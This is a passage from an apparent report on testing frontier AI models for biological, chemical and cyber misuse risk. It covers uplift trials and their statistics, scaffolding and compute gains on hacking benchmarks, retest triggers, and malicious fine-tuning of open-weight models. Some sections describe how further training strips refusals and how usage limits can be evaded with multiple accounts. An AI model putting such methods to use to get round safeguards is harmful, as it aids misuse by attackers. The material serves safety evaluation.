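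That ratio compares rubric scores, which may not rise in proportion to the chance of success. Hindustan Times describes later Anthropic trials in which PhD-level experts using the company's Mythos and Opus models worked faster and wrote better virology protocols than experts using only the internet. Yet every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. Graders would find uplift in such a trial if they gave partial credit, but none if they counted only protocols that work.

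### Large gains at the computer

In Zhang and colleagues' Scale AI study, novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test with models and 5% without them. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41% and 10%. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks and could compare answers from several models. Novices with models also beat the expert average on three of the four tests that had one, although those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

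Zhang and colleagues describe these gains as novices with models being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rather than the success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5.

The study is less firmly randomised than the headline suggests. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy did the written tests, with access to models on some tasks but not others. Another 47 people with technical training did the longer programming tasks, usually one each. Even thousands of answers from ten people would reveal little about how much uplift varies from person to person. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better than typical novices at getting help from them.

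Models brought no gain on one long virology design task, where participants scored 53% with them and 58% without. All participants received the published paper that documented the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task therefore tested how well people could read the right literature rather than find it. If so, much of a model's value to novices lies in finding the right source, and a test that gives the source to everyone will miss that value. A problem with the task instructions and some refusals by the models make this result harder to interpret.

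The models often did better on their own than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which is another reason for an inability argument to use the model's own score when that score is higher.

### Small numbers in the laboratory

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet laboratory, where people handle cells and chemicals. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this favourable to it about 26% of the time. With only one success in the control group, all five people with the model would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant.

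The paper reports four successes with the model and three without it after a second attempt. But its account of the control group lists only two, one on the first attempt and one on the second. Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck, so these are not success rates for people working without human help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for detailed descriptions of where people succeed and fail instead of relying on statistical significance. These descriptions can reveal problems that don't show up in a pass rate. In preliminary work, for example, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But an inability argument has to establish an upper limit on how much the model helps, and a description of how ten people performed can't establish one.

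They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because easy tasks leave little room for improvement. Hong and colleagues' tasks turned out to be too hard. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but few people in either group finished.

Participants had to learn pipetting, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome measured was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous conversations, so these can't explain the low success rate.

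### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

In the group with models, 4 of 77 people completed the core tasks, or 5.2%. In the group without, 5 of 76 did, or 6.6%. The difference is −1.4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval comes from the standard error:

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

−1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ −9 to +6 percentage points

The result is compatible with models making novices much less likely to succeed, but also with models almost doubling their success rate, from 6.6% to more than 12%. Hong and colleagues' more careful interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

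If the models had truly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, the trial would probably have missed it. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With this many participants and the significance test that Hong and colleagues used, the power to detect that doubling was only about 29%. They estimate 36% for a doubling of the odds, which is a slightly smaller effect, so they probably used a less strict approximation.

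To support a claim of "no meaningful uplift", researchers need an equivalence test, which succeeds only if the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift falls below a limit they set in advance. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, because a small trial produces a wide interval and will usually fail the test. In an ordinary significance test, a small trial is more likely to give the reassuring result that there was no significant uplift.

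The number of people needed depends on the limit and on how often people succeed. If both groups truly have the same success rate p, and the limit is a rise of δ, the approximate number in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The first 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring the model safe at 5%. The second gives the trial a 95% chance of passing a model that has no effect, which is the power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. If p is 6.6% and the limit is a doubling, δ is also 6.6 percentage points and n is about 310. The trial would have needed four times as many people.

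A trial would need fewer people if the task were easier. If 30% of people succeeded without a model, a trial with about 50 people in each group could rule out a doubling of the success rate. The developer would then have to argue that a model unable to double the success rate on the easier task couldn't double it on the harder one either.

The conclusion also depends on the limit the developer set beforehand. The interval for the ratio ends at 2.62, so a developer with a fivefold limit could use this trial as evidence that mid-2025 models stayed below it for novices in that laboratory, but a developer with a twofold limit could not.

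Other results from the same trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of people with access to models succeeded, against 55% without (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. That count exaggerates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, but the direction of the difference was fairly consistent.

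Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable different effect sizes are given the data. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that AI models helped at all. They decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned analysis.

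An uplift of 1.42 at every step would make a project of five independent steps almost six times as likely to succeed. But the steps in this trial were not independent, and the estimated uplift for the three core tasks together in the same analysis was only 1.32. Both estimates are too uncertain to show whether small gains accumulate in practice.

### Why gains on written tests shrank in the laboratory

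Models from the same period raised novices' accuracy about 3.5-fold on computer-based tasks, but didn't measurably help them finish laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' study had low power, so it could have missed a modest effect. Low power doesn't easily explain the whole gap, though, because even the upper end of their interval, 2.62, is below 3.5.

Different baselines explain part of the gap. Novices without models scored about 5% on the computer-based tasks, so scores with models could be many times higher. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without models, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the success rate would have been only about 1.8 times as high. But a high baseline can't explain the lack of a clear gain in DNA assembly and virus production, where few people succeeded in either group.

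Another explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In interviews for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), many scientists doubted that AI could match it. One thought that AI could help draft small parts of an experiment but could not plan a whole one across workstations, which takes first-hand knowledge of the laboratory. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

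The results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Researchers had expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet novices did surprisingly well at it, and models helped more clearly with it than with any other task. Participants struggled to get useful help with DNA assembly, where the models often made mistakes in analysing sequences and recommending fragments. People who used the models requested materials sooner than the control group, but were about as likely to request the correct ones.

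Those mistakes are surprising because Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to participants, matched or beat human experts on multiple-choice tests of DNA sequence manipulation and cloning. But a multiple-choice question supplies the relevant facts and lists the right answer among the options, while participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, give the model the right details and recognise a bad answer.

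The most important difference between the two trials may be that Zhang and colleagues' novices, working at a computer, could give a model an expert's question unchanged, while Hong and colleagues' novices, working in a laboratory, had only a goal. Joe Torres, who co-authored the laboratory trial, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

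More skilled users might have got more from the models. Participants received four hours of general training in using language models before the trial. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse photographs. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so any benefit would have to come from using them more skilfully.

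If novices fail because they lack manual skill, a later model that gives better answers in writing may add little. If they fail because the model recommends the wrong DNA fragments, a more accurate model removes the obstacle. Torres says that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences. A developer who cites the 2025 laboratory result for a newer model therefore has to show that the obstacle remains, or run another trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

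Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the same study, told Hindustan Times that nobody should dismiss the fact that some novices produced a virus. Both views fit the data, because Torres is describing how little the models helped, while Righetti is describing how capable the participants were overall.

### How Amazon's criteria count uplift

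Gupta and colleagues tried to define material uplift in advance. They recruited people who had typically taken at least one college course in the subject but had no degree in it, and assigned them to one of three groups. The paper reports 527 participants, but its group sizes add up to 531.

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Write an attack plan using the internet | Revise the plan with the model |
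| B | Write an attack plan using the internet | Do not take part |
| C | Write an attack plan with the model | Do not take part |

This design measures two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people create a plan with the model, measured by comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use the model to refine an existing plan, measured by comparing the two versions of group A's plans. Technical and operational experts scored the plans without knowing whether the writers had used the model.

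The second comparison has no control group that revised its plans without the model. Group A had four extra hours on the second day, and some of its improvement may be due to that time rather than the model. This would make revisionist uplift look larger than it is.

For material uplift, at least one of the experts' measures had to pass three requirements:

- The difference was statistically significant for both generative and revisionist uplift.
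- It remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.
- It was at least 10% of the measure's range in both comparisons.

Only the radiological domain met this standard. The model produced no material uplift for chemical, biological or nuclear plans, although experts rated some of its instruction expert-level in every domain, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry.

Each requirement makes a false alarm less likely. Suppose the experts score 20 independent measures and the model has no effect. At the usual 5% limit, the chance of at least one significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The correction lowers the limit to 0.25% for each measure and the overall chance to about 5%. If the two comparisons are also independent, the chance that any measure shows a significant difference in both is about 1 in 8,000.

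The same requirements make real uplift harder to detect. Suppose the model improves a measure by half a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider a moderate effect. With 45 people using the model and 90 without, roughly the size of Amazon's groups, the generative comparison would detect this effect about 78% of the time at the 5% significance level, or about 39% after correction for 20 measures. If the revisionist comparison has the same power and is independent, both would detect it only 15% of the time. Uplift on many measures is more likely to be detected, since one measure is enough, but the developer can still easily report "no material uplift" when there is some.

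The rule's minimum increase can make a finding of material uplift impossible. Technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if they had given every plan written without it a 0% chance, the increase would have been only 2.6 percentage points. The rule requires 10 percentage points, so this measure couldn't have shown material uplift, however many times higher the chance was with the model. For rare and catastrophic outcomes, a small increase in percentage points may be the main concern.

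Amazon's rule that uplift is material only if it reaches the limit in both comparisons is also hard to justify in an inability argument. Gupta and colleagues found significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain. An attacker can choose whichever way of using the model works better, so a model that helps people write plans from scratch is dangerous even if it makes existing plans worse. An inability argument therefore needs evidence that uplift is below the limit in both comparisons.

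Amazon's criteria are better suited to confirming uplift. The rule is so strict that the radiological result is unlikely to be due to chance. Amazon responded before wider release by adding training data aimed at the kinds of help the trial had revealed and updating the filters that moderate the model's conversations. In a retest under the same framework, the mitigated model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

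The retest supports a claim about the mitigated model. It isn't evidence of inability, because it doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge, learned to refuse, or had its answers blocked by a filter. The original trial, in which the underlying model gave material uplift, is still the relevant evidence about that model.

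## Scaffolding, tools and computing added after the assessment

Elicitation tests and uplift trials measure what people can get from a model with the methods available at the time. The developer then offers the model for months or years, while outsiders write better software around it and computing gets cheaper. An inability argument has to cover the model as people will use it throughout that period, which Clymer and colleagues call the deployment window. They expect a regulator to reassess the case if the developer wants to extend the window, much as companies in other industries have to renew their certificates.

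### How an unchanged model comes to do more

A better scaffold changes what information reaches the model and what the model can do with it, without altering the model's parameters. If the scaffold keeps notes, the model can build on its earlier work. With a debugger, it can see where its last attempt went wrong. A larger token budget lets it reason for longer or take more steps, and extra attempts help when a person or program can recognise the one that worked. A scaffold can also run several copies of the model together, with one dividing up the work and the others doing or checking the parts.

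The buffer-overflow tests on which GPT-4 Turbo went from 5% to a perfect score show how these changes combine. They come from *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), a set of security tests by Meta. Meta gave each model a program's source code and asked for a single input that would exploit it, without letting the model write out its reasoning. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

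Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, repeated the tests with a scaffold called Naptime. The model could now browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, taking up to 16 steps per attempt. Software checked whether each attempt had succeeded. The table gives the buffer-overflow scores as percentages, starting with Glazunov and Brand's rerun of Meta's prompt.

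| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 19 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 20 | 71 | 100 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 40 | 99 |

GPT-4 Turbo earned only partial credit in twenty attempts with Meta's prompt, but it earned most of the credit in a single attempt with the scaffold. The scaffold barely helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand think that smaller models struggle to chain several tool calls reliably. A scaffold's failure to help one model is therefore weak evidence that it won't help a stronger one.

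Adding one sentence to the prompt to tell the model that there was a flaw to exploit also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 26% to as much as 72%.

A retest can also overstate a model's ability. On Meta's harder memory-corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo went from 16% to 76% with Naptime, but some of the programs could be crashed in a much easier way than intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed this flaw, the score was 55%.

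Reported scores on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles, also rose. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 puzzles it tried, and the benchmark's creators reported 40 of 100 for GPT-4. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported 81 of 85.

That comparison mixes different models and different sets of puzzles. The team excluded 15 puzzles, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer worked, and this alone raises GPT-4's score from 40% to 47%. GPT-4o's results give a more direct comparison. It solved 26 of the remaining 85 puzzles with one attempt in the original setup, and 79 with five attempts in the improved one.

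The improvements were ordinary. The model wrote down a thought before each command and made a plan partway through. It saw its whole history instead of the last five commands, could take 30 turns instead of 10, and worked on a machine with common hacking tools installed. No single change was decisive. The agent solved three fewer puzzles without the planning step and four fewer with only ten turns. The score rose steadily over weeks of work, which suggests that anyone willing to spend those weeks could have gained the same capability.

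Some of the gain may come from memorization. Turtayev and colleagues saw agents submit answers that belonged to other puzzles, which suggests that the models' training data may have included the benchmark. When the researchers asked an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, although seven of those were easy enough to solve in a turn or two. They could not determine whether memorization contributed, but still believed that the improvement was genuine.

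### Two scores on the same day

The test setup still makes a large difference in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its standard harness (another word for a scaffold used in testing) is deliberately plain, so that every company's model faces the same conditions.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to that harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. When the history grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

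OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the benchmark's organisers found a comparable effect on OpenAI's next flagship model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on the model's launch day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing long histories. By then the standard harness let the model carry forward notes of its choice, so it no longer started afresh each time. The gap was widest at the "low" reasoning setting, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

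The better harness also cost less, about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000. A developer can't assume outsiders will need a bigger budget than its own testers to get a better result.

ARC Prize treats the standard harness score as a comparison of models under equal conditions, and the other score as a measure of what a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. An inability argument should rely on the higher score, because an attacker has no reason to limit a model to the standard harness.

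None of these cases shows that a model could carry out a real attack. Every program in Meta's tests contained a flaw that the model could reach in a known way, whereas a human researcher spends much of the time deciding where in a large system to look. Glazunov and Brand thought that models still had to improve substantially before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals. An inability argument that cited Meta's 5% would have lost that evidence, although its conclusion about GPT-4 Turbo might still have been true.

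These cases also favour scaffolds because a program checks within seconds or minutes whether the agent has succeeded. Laboratory work seldom gives such quick feedback, so rapid repeated attempts should help less there, though they could still help with the parts of a biology project done at a computer.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

A rise of ten points on one benchmark may be trivial and on another enormous. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and that a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to match it. Then

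compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. The table gives three more estimates.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
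| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times higher |

Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, of which those percentages would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people can afford these amounts than can afford to train a frontier model.

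The unit lets an author compare such gains with a safety margin. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because a similar model with ten times the training compute also fails the dangerous task. An enhancement that improves performance on that task as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would exceed the margin the developer has shown.

But Davidson and colleagues took these estimates from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Most enhancements help in a narrow area, whereas more training compute tends to help everywhere. Nobody had established how the gains from several enhancements combine. Current models also already include some of the 2023 gains. For example, OpenAI now trains its models to reason before they answer, so an evaluator shouldn't expect the gain from step-by-step reasoning a second time.

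### What more computing buys in 2026

More recent work studies inference compute, the computing a model uses while it performs a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models larger token budgets, compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer. Newer models made better use of the large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test that keeps the same small budget from year to year will therefore understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a curve over a range of budgets instead of as one number.

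The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same pattern on its private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the institute increased the budget, so a developer who stopped at the smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as failures.

It is often hard to tell how much of a scaffold's benefit comes from extra computing. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 with the model and its reasoning setting unchanged, and the ones that scored higher also cost more to run. Extra reasoning may have caused the gains, but an agent that gets further into a game also has more to do, so some of the extra cost could be a result of doing better.

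More computing doesn't always help. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, a higher reasoning setting made GPT-5.6 Terra use 12% more tokens and lowered its score by 1.0 point, which is within the range of chance. Merging three runs into one answer, or taking a majority vote, changed the score by half a point or less. Using the correct answer to choose the best of the three runs added 4.5 points. The agent had produced better answers but couldn't tell which they were, so this model would be more useful to an expert who could judge its work.

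### Setting a margin and an alert level

Scaffolding, tools and computing added after the assessment will probably make the model somewhat more capable, so a developer needs a margin of safety large enough to cover the gain. To measure the margin for cyberattacks, testers might have the model attack harder and harder targets, starting with a small practice program and moving on to a realistic but undefended network, until it fails. The margin is the gap between the hardest target the model can handle and a real attack.

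The developer can then set an alert level below the dangerous one and act when the model reaches it. Davidson and colleagues call the gap between the two levels a safety buffer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies' cyber frameworks have tiers that require action well before risk becomes intolerable.

Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of component tasks. The developer judges that a score of 50% would be dangerous and sets an alert at 35%. Better scaffolds raise the unchanged model's score by 5 percentage points a quarter.

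- time to the alert = (35 − 20) / 5 = 3 quarters
- time to danger = (50 − 20) / 5 = 6 quarters

If the forecast is right, the model will be at the alert level when it is retested after nine months, and the developer will have another nine months to prepare safeguards. If gains are instead 10 points a quarter, the model will already be at 50% by that retest. A retest after three months would show 30% instead of the expected 25%, and the developer would have six months left. Quarterly tests are much safer than a single test timed to the forecast.

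Now suppose that halfway through the second quarter someone publishes a scaffold that adds 20 points at once.

| Months after the first test | Steady gains | With a jump at 4.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 50% |
| 9 | 35% | 55% |
| 18 | 50% | 70% |

The quarterly tests record scores of 20%, 25% and then 50%. The alert gives no warning because no test falls in the six weeks when the score is between the alert and danger levels.

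To allow for jumps, the developer has to set the alert lower:

alert = danger level − largest plausible jump − (gain per quarter × quarters needed to respond)

The response time includes the wait for the next test and the time needed to install safeguards. With tests every quarter and one more quarter for safeguards, the alert should be at 50 − 20 − 5 × 2 = 20%. The model in the example has already reached that level. If the safeguards are ready in advance, the alert can rise to 25%, and the developer still has a quarter before the model reaches it.

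A plausible size for the jump is the hardest number to estimate. Gains as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 points or GPT-4o's move from 26 to 79 puzzles would make the argument in this example fail, but both started from plain setups. A developer that has elicited its model thoroughly will have captured much of that gain before release. It can estimate the rest by checking how far outsiders later beat the scores it published for earlier models.

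### When partial scores mislead

The calculation above assumes that the score rises smoothly as the model gets closer to causing harm. UK AISI's tests on a simulated corporate network show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps with up to 100 million tokens per run. Someone who took this to mean that models were halfway to completing the attack might have expected it to be a long time before any model finished.

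Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about two months later, finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, UK AISI reported. That outcome, the one an attacker cares about, had not been observed before, yet the average number of steps completed rose by only six, to 22. The three successful attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps the model completed, so the other seven averaged about 18, close to its predecessor's typical result.

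An AI model can average only half the steps of a task and still be close to completing all of them. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and any failure ends the attempt. The model completes about 15 steps on average, yet it finishes 0.95³², or 19%, of its attempts. If it succeeds at each step 97.5% of the time, the average rises to about 22 steps and the share of attempts it finishes rises to 44%.

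Real steps vary in difficulty, and one obstacle may stop nearly every attempt until a model gets past it. Testers should therefore record where and why each attempt ended, as well as the average. They should also be careful about what they conclude when no run succeeds completely. By the usual 95% standard, ten such runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so Opus 4.6 itself might have finished occasionally if UK AISI had run it more often.

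A model that can finish the range may still be unable to breach a company. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such ranges may have no one defending the network. A developer can count that difference toward its margin only if it has evidence of how much defenders would slow the model down.

### Gains of the old model and gains of the new one

Mythos Preview is a different model from Opus 4.6 and needs its own safety case, so its success didn't refute any claim about Opus 4.6. The forecast of 5 points a quarter in the example likewise has to describe one unchanged model. A figure taken from a public leaderboard will usually combine the effects of new models and new scaffolds.

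The network range results roughly separate the effect of newer models from the effect of a larger token budget. At a fixed budget of 10 million tokens per run, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens raised its average to about 16 steps, with no change to the model and no special skill on the tester's part. The scores had not levelled off, so 16 was not the model's limit.

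The best way to measure how much a fixed model gains from later scaffolds and computing budgets is to keep a copy, rerun it with each new scaffold and budget, and record the highest score so far. The original test set has to stay private so that nobody tunes a scaffold to it.

A newer model can make an older one more capable by writing scaffolds for it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) tested scaffolds that various models wrote for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, whose parameters did not change. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself helped somewhat, but the high scores came with scaffolds from stronger models. The release of a more capable model, even by another company, is therefore a reason to retest older ones. An attacker with access to the stronger model might use it directly, but might prefer the older one if it is cheaper or has weaker safeguards.

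### When to test again

An inability argument needs an expiry date, after which the developer can no longer rely on it without new tests. In the example, reserving 20 points for a sudden jump leaves 10 points for steady progress, so the claim should expire after two quarters at the latest. If safeguards take a quarter to install, the developer must start the new assessment after the first quarter.

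Dates alone can't catch a jump in the middle of a quarter. The developer should also commit in advance to retesting when certain events occur:

- someone publishes a scaffold that clearly beats the developer's own best result with the same model or a similar one
- the developer gives the model a new tool, a longer memory or the ability to run several copies together
- token prices fall far enough that an attacker could afford a much larger budget than the testers used
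- a more capable model appears that could write scaffolds or plans for this one
- reports of real misuse show people using the model in a way the tests left out

Each trigger needs a number where possible, such as a rise of 5 points or a tenfold fall in price. Otherwise, a company under pressure can always decide that the latest scaffold isn't different enough to meet the trigger.

The Frontier Model Forum describes companies testing before and after they add safeguards, and again close to release to capture late improvements in training. The triggers extend that schedule past release. Goemans and colleagues propose attaching the revision procedure to the safety case, so a reviewer can judge it before the developer has to use it.

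### If the claim fails while the developer hosts the model

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond quickly. It can cut token budgets, switch off a risky tool, limit how many copies one customer runs at once, or restrict the most dangerous subjects to vetted users. It can also add filters, monitor use more closely, or move customers back to an older model. In an emergency, it can take the model offline. Warning the people who defend likely targets also helps, since they may be able to fix the weakness before many attackers find it.

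After any of these steps except full withdrawal, the developer is making a control argument. A limit of 10 million tokens per user, for example, is a safeguard that a capable user may get around by opening several accounts. The developer therefore has to test whether the restrictions work, and adding more of them can't restore the inability claim.

These measures also cannot undo anything the model did before the developer noticed the problem, so the developer should search its logs of past conversations for the newly discovered kind of misuse. The measures have no effect on a stolen copy of the model, and whoever holds it can combine it with any scaffold published later. A developer that doubts its weights are secure should set its margin as if it could never withdraw the model.

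## Fine-tuning after the assessment, and open-weight release

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, which changes its parameters; scaffolds and larger token budgets do not. Publishing the weights makes this possible for everyone, so an inability argument for an open-weight model has to cover every version that an attacker could realistically make from it.

### What further training can change

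Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, bring out skill it already has, or add knowledge it lacks. Removing refusals is easy, and people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, but this doesn't affect an inability argument based on tests of a helpful-only version. The other two effects matter. If fine-tuning brings out a skill that the testers missed, their score was too low, whereas if it adds knowledge, their score was right for the original model but doesn't describe the fine-tuned one.

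The Chinese company Z.ai has shown how large the gains can be. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, that model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and every improvement came from post-training (the stage after a model's initial training on a huge body of text). ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another exploitation test, the number of tasks solved within two hours rose from 29 to 105, out of 869.

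Z.ai reported these figures itself, and few attackers have the staff and computers of an AI company. But a developer that had claimed in June that nobody could train GLM-5.2 to score above 40% on ExploitBench would have been wrong by August. The size of the gain would also have been hard to forecast. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. Even so, according to Z.ai's model card, the capability developed faster than the company expected.

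### Why publishing the weights leaves so little else to rely on

A developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the measures available to a host, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* pointed out in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, counted about 410,000 downloads of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in one month. Some were surely repeat downloads, but Z.ai couldn't get the copies back by deleting the page.

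The safety margin for an open-weight model therefore has to last as long as the model is useful to an attacker, whereas for a hosted model it only has to last until the next assessment.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could by training it to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Developers had usually reported how often an open model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argued that malicious fine-tuning was needed because refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can retrain.

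"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant training data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The fine-tuning relied mainly on reinforcement learning and used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The researchers compared the retrained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

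Training substantially improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

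In cybersecurity, scores on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges rose slightly after training, by an amount that chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. Training on worked solutions and letting the model choose between several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain even after this training. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, without significantly advancing the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

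This was a much stronger test than counting refusals, but it had weaknesses, several of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training data was fairly small and contained no real-world examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although an attacker might find similar ones.

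The low cyber scores are less reassuring than they look. Most failures came from general faults such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches. Fine-tuning on hacking challenges didn't fix these faults, but a better scaffold might, and outsiders can build one at any time after release. The zeros on the simulated networks also don't show that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which scored zero too.

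The comparison with o3 supports an inability argument only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below the threshold for High capability, and the study doesn't measure how far below it o3 was. In biology the gap may have been small, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High when it published the study.

Another weakness makes the comparison with open models err on the side of caution. The researchers didn't retrain the competing models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

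### How developers and governments assessed releases in 2026

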